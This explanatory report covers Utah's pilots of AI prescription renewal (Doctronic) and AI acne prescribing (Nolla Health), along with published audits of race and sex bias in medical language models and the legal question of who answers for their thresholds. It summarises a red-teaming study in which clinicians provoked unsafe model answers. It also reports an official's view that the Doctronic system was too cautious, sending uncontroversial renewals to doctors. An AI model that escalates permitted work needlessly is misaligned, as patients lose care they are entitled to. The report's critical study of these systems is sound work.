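Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend particular state rules while a company tests an AI product. The office used this power to let Doctronic, a telehealth company, start renewing prescriptions by AI in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on the pill bottle. The system compares the label with a national record of dispensed drugs and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It may renew about 190 drugs, including statins, blood thinners and metformin, a common diabetes drug. It may not renew controlled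 substances, or start or change a treatment.

In a pilot that began in the autumn, Nolla Health's app goes further and writes first prescriptions for acne, limited to treatments applied to the skin (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). In both pilots, doctors check less as the number of prescriptions grows.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (first prescriptions) |
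|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal for the first 250 patients | A doctor approves every prescription for 100 patients |
| 2 | Doctors check every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors check prescriptions afterwards, every day, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors check a sample each week |

From January to September 2026, patients made 2,317 refill requests through Doctronic, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter, according to company data quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, thinks the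 system has been too cautious and often sends uncontroversial requests to doctors.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement late, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal, a reason that does not cover the later stages.

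The doctors' main worry is missing information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that a dispensing record leaves out laboratory results, blood pressure and new diagnoses, and that these matter most in long-term illness, the kind of care the pilot covers. In a comment on the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Metformin, for example, is contraindicated on its American label for patients with an eGFR below 30. A system without the patient's creatinine results has to rely on what the patient remembers. For a Black man whose eGFR falls just below 30 under the new kidney equation, whether he appears eligible for the drug depends on how old his last report is.

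The office replies that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs with no more information, and that missed medicines also do harm, causing 125,000 American deaths a year by one estimate. It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it. However, an expert quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before handing over a blood-pressure drug, which weakens the comparison with pharmacists. The office also argues that the list excludes drugs that need routine blood tests, yet in its own memorandum it names blood creatinine as relevant to metformin, which was on the list.

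The benchmarks in the Doctronic agreement don't compare patient groups. The company reports approval rates, agreement with doctors, requests for a human, and satisfaction, but doesn't break them down by sex, age or race. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page to look at effects on specific populations later. Small numbers would make this difficult now. Fewer than 2% of Utah's residents are Black, so the first 250 patients probably included about four Black people. The system could be wrong much more often for them than for others, and no one could tell from so few cases.

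Nolla's app uses images of the patient's face, so patients don't need to report their skin colour. In 2022 Daneshjou and colleagues tested three AI models for skin disease on photographs of varied skin tones and found that they performed worse on dark skin. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but this is an overall figure, so the system could still perform worse on dark skin.

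### A cut-off that nobody wrote down

A hospital can find and change the cut-off in a kidney calculator or a printed troponin protocol. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from text that contains both old and new limits, and no one decides which should prevail. Developers can set a limit in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, or let the model search for current guidelines. Without such help, a model whose training ended before August 2026 cannot reflect the current definition of a heart attack, which now requires sex-specific troponin limits.

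An auditor can still measure the threshold a model uses in practice. For example, she could send the same question with troponin readings from 10 to 40 ng/L, twenty times at each level, and count how often the answer advises same-day care. The model's effective threshold is the reading at which half the answers do so. She could then repeat the test for a woman, a man and a person who does not mention their sex. If the threshold is 26 ng/L in all three versions, the model is applying the old shared limit, even if it gives the new definition when asked.

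The patient's group may also be uncertain. A hospital record normally states a patient's sex, but in a chat the user may mention it, the software may carry it over from an earlier conversation, or the model may guess it from a name or writing style. Two people who report the same test result can then get different advice because of a guess that neither of them can see.

An AI assistant's mistakes are also more uniform than doctors' mistakes. Doctors misread results in different ways, and a second doctor may catch one doctor's error. If 100,000 women ask one assistant about Abbott readings between 16 and 26 ng/L and it wrongly reassures 10% of them, it makes the same kind of error 10,000 times, and a woman who asks it again is likely to get the same wrong answer. The developer can correct the fault for everyone within days, though, far faster than laboratories replaced the race coefficient.

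### Old formulas and new versions

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions, five times each. Some questions concerned formulas, such as how to calculate eGFR, and others probed false beliefs, such as the belief that Black people have thicker skin. Every model gave some race-based answers, and a model's answer to the same question could change between runs. When asked about eGFR, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supported the race adjustment two years after the American task force had replaced it, and gave a poorly supported explanation based on Black people's muscle mass.

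Newer versions do not reliably remove such errors. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine* (2025), Chang and colleagues asked 80 clinicians, students and engineers to provoke bad answers with realistic medical cases. Reviewers judged 20.1% of 1,504 answers inappropriate because of safety, privacy, accuracy or bias. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16% for GPT-4 and 20.4% for the later GPT-4o. Of the acceptable GPT-3.5 answers, 21.5% became unacceptable in an updated model, so an audit needs to be repeated when the model changes.

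No published study appears to have repeated the nine questions on the models available in late 2026. Those models would probably do well, since recent textbooks include the 2021 kidney equation. A harder test would be to have a patient paste in an old laboratory report without knowing that it contains a race adjustment.

### Advice that changes with the description of the patient

Most audits of bias change one detail of a case and keep the rest the same. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, took 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real and half invented, and wrote each in 32 versions, one with no description of the patient and 31 with a label such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income". Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health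 assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled high-income.

Because only the label changed, the label must have caused the difference. In effect, the models applied a lower threshold of evidence of illness for sending one group to urgent care and a higher one for scanning another. Some of this could be defensible. For example, a doctor may reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital at a lower level of risk because the patient has nowhere to recover. Differences in scanning based on wealth are harder to defend, because wealth does not make a scan more useful.

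In an earlier test on heart attacks, *ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management* (Zhang et al., 2023) found that GPT-3.5 recommended less of the treatment in the guidelines when the patient was female, African American or Hispanic. The largest gaps were in angiography, stress tests and high-dose statins, which real patients also receive unequally. A model trained on records and articles about such care can learn the same inequality.

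Removing a patient's gender from a message only partly prevents unequal advice. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) altered patients' messages in ways that had no medical meaning, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or hesitant wording, or removing gender words. Across four models, the changes made advice to manage the illness at home roughly 7 to 9% more frequent. The models made more mistakes for women even when the messages contained no references to gender.

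The main triage audit of 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's new health product on 60 cases written by doctors. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as race, sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms. The product recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, a relative's reassurance made a change of advice far more likely (odds ratio 11.7), usually towards less urgent care. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out differences that would matter. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind the product, so the failure rates may be out of date.

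Written cases also leave out the patient's part in the conversation. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomised 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three chatbots or their usual sources to decide what to do in an invented medical situation. When the chatbots were given the full description directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important facts or misunderstood the answer. An assistant that applies the right troponin limit for women can still give bad advice if a woman doesn't mention her chest pain.

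### Differences that a model should keep

An audit that counts every difference between groups as bias would penalise a model for using separate troponin limits. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Angelina Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for the opposite mistake, treating groups the same when they should get different answers. Its 16,000 questions, in eight sets, also include cases where the answers should not differ. Some questions concern facts, such as laws that treat men and women differently, and others concern values.

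The benchmarks score two abilities. Difference awareness is the share of questions needing different treatment on which the model correctly gives it. Contextual awareness is the share of the model's differences in treatment that were warranted. A model that always treats people alike scores zero on difference awareness, and one that differentiates on every question scores badly on contextual awareness. Some models with almost perfect results on older bias tests did much worse on difference awareness. Instructing a model to avoid bias, a common remedy, tended to lower its difference awareness further.

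None of the eight sets covers laboratory limits, but the method transfers easily. A medical version would pair a question that needs a group difference, such as one about a troponin result, with a question that no longer does, such as one about an eGFR. A system told to always ignore sex and race would fail the first question, and a system told to personalise by sex and race could fail the second.

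### A woman asks about a troponin of 22 ng/L

Suppose a woman finds a troponin result of 22 ng/L on her hospital's website and asks an assistant whether it is normal. The assistant should first ask about symptoms. If she has chest pain or pressure now, or sudden breathlessness, fainting, cold sweats, or pain spreading to the arm, back or jaw, it should tell her to call an ambulance without waiting to learn her sex, her age or the name of the test. A man with the same symptoms needs the same advice, and so does someone with a normal reading, because troponin takes time to rise.

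If she has no symptoms now, the assistant needs to know when and why the hospital took the sample, whether there was a second reading, and which test the laboratory used. A result of 22 is above the women's limit on the Abbott test but well below it on the Siemens one. The assistant should then ask for her sex and explain that the answer depends on it, rather than guess from her name or style. In a 2022 study of healthy transgender people, Greene and colleagues found that troponin followed hormone treatment more closely than sex at birth, so the assistant should tell anyone taking hormones that the men's and women's limits may not fit them exactly. It has no reason to ask for or infer race, because ethnicity has no significant effect on the limits.

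For an Abbott result, the assistant should give the limit of 16 ng/L for women and cite the 2026 international definition as its source. It should say that 22 ng/L suggests some damage to the heart muscle and that a heart attack is one of several possible causes, without diagnosing one. It should also explain that a hospital that uses a single limit of 26 ng/L for everyone may have reported the result as normal.

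How quickly she should act is a separate decision with its own threshold. If finding a missed heart attack is worth 50 times the trouble of an unnecessary phone call, she should call when her risk is above 1/51, or about 2%. In High-STEACS, about a third of the women who were identified by the new limits and had an agreed diagnosis had a type 1 heart attack. A woman who went to hospital with chest pain in the past few days should therefore contact that hospital the same day. If the test was months ago and she has been well since, an appointment with her own doctor is enough. Because a call is so little trouble, a man with 22 ng/L and recent chest pain should probably make one too, although his reading is below the male limit.

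### A man asks about an old eGFR

Suppose a 50-year-old Black man finds a laboratory report from before the equation changed. The report lists his creatinine as 1.5 mg/dl and his eGFR as 62 on a line marked "African American" and 53 on another line. He asks whether he has kidney disease, for which the cut-off is 60.

A careless assistant might remove the race adjustment from an eGFR of 62 by dividing it by 1.159, and report 53. That is the result of the old equation without its race coefficient, which gives Black patients too low a figure. The assistant should instead recalculate from the creatinine with the 2021 equation, which gives 56. Correcting 62, 53 and 56 for each method's typical error in Black participants gives about 58, 60 and 60, so the three estimates are closer than they seem.

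The assistant needs the patient's creatinine with its units, his age when the laboratory took the sample, and his sex. It does not need his race and should not infer it from his name or where he lives. It can ask for the wording of the report to find out whether the old figure was calculated with the race coefficient. It should also ask which country he is in, because a European laboratory that uses the 2009 equation without the coefficient would report an eGFR of 53. If he is in the United States, the answer should name the 2021 CKD-EPI equation and the cut-off.

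Because the estimate is old and close to the cut-off, the assistant can usefully suggest a new blood test that includes cystatin C and a urine test for protein. An eGFR of 56 is not an emergency. The man should get urgent care if he is passing little or no urine, is confused or severely breathless, or has a new result far below his previous ones. If the recalculated figure makes him consider stopping a drug, he should ask a doctor or pharmacist first. If he is waiting for a transplant in the United States, the assistant can tell him that candidates registered as Black may be able to have their waiting time backdated. He can check this without stating his race.

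### Four possible defaults

A developer cannot foresee every test and every patient, so an assistant needs a general policy. The table shows four such policies applied to these two people, assuming the woman's result came from the Abbott test.

| Policy | Troponin of 22, woman | Old eGFR of 62, Black man |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current guideline | Above her limit of 16 | Recalculated as 56 |
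| Use one rule for every group | Below the shared limit of 26 | Recalculated as 56 |
| Show both results | Above the women's limit, below the shared one | 62 with the old equation, 56 with the new |
| Leave it to a clinician | No interpretation | No interpretation |

If the assistant follows the guideline, the patient's doctor can check its source. But guidelines can be wrong for a group. The new kidney equation underestimates Black patients' kidney function, and nobody has yet shown that the troponin limits improve women's health. Guidelines also differ between countries, so a developer has to choose one.

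A single rule for everyone is easy to test and legally safe in the United States, and in the kidney case it matches the guideline. In the troponin case, an AI system following it would reassure a woman whose result counts as heart injury under the international definition. A developer who chose this policy to avoid discrimination would make the mistake that Wang and Phan's benchmark measures.

Showing both results is honest, especially when the person has not stated their sex. However, it leaves a medical decision to the person least equipped to make it, and a frightened patient may choose the more reassuring number. For eGFR, it would also present a withdrawn formula as a current option.

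Deferring to a clinician protects the company better than it protects the patient. According to one estimate in Utah's memorandum, about 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, and someone who cannot get an appointment may do nothing. If an assistant defers on every result, people will also learn to ignore its advice to see a doctor, even when they need one.

By default, an AI assistant should use the current guideline for the patient's country and test, and state the guideline's name, date and cut-off. If the patient prefers not to share an attribute that would change the answer, the assistant should show the result for each possibility and base its advice on the most cautious one. It should address emergency symptoms before any of this, and refer decisions about starting or stopping a drug to a clinician.

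### Who answers for the threshold

When a hospital adopts a troponin limit, a laboratory director approves it and a licensed doctor acts on it. With a chatbot, the company that trains the model, the company that builds the product and writes its prompt, and sometimes a regulator share control of the result. The product company is best placed to choose the cut-offs because it knows what patients will use the product for. It can keep a dated list of cut-offs and their sources, test every new version with the patient's sex and race stated, changed and left out, and name a clinician who approves the list. The model's developer has to tell the product company when an update changes the answers.

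Utah's written agreement with Doctronic assigns some of these duties. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, requires monthly reports and preserves patients' right to sue. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) praises the arrangement for settling responsibility in advance. But the agreement also shields the doctor named as prescriber from state discipline over these renewals and frees the system from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient. In May the AI office objected to the company's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Nonalgorithmic reports in November that the terms still cap damages and require individual arbitration. A patient harmed by a wrong threshold would therefore find it hard to use the right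 to sue, and there may be no record of the information the system had. Public Citizen's *Letter to the Utah Department of Commerce* asks the state to suspend the renewals until it has reviewed their legality and safety.

Section 1557, the federal health anti-discrimination law, applies to a hospital that offers patients a chatbot, because the hospital takes federal money. It does not apply to a company that takes no federal money and sells directly to the public. Utah's waiver does not change federal law, so whether Section 1557 applies to Doctronic depends on its funding. A covered hospital may still have trouble applying the duty to identify tools that use race or sex, because a language model has no input field for either but uses both whenever a patient types them.

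Medical device law looks like a better fit. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules, but only software for health professionals who can check its reasoning. A product that interprets troponin results for patients is therefore not exempt. However, software is a device only if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and the makers of general chatbots state that theirs are not intended for either. European device law also depends on the maker's stated purpose.

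The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and it has signalled a hands-off approach. Doctronic considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so Nolla's acne prescriptions may also need FDA permission. Manufacturers of troponin tests must submit data on healthy women and men to regulators before selling the tests, but a chatbot can interpret the results for millions of people without any such review.
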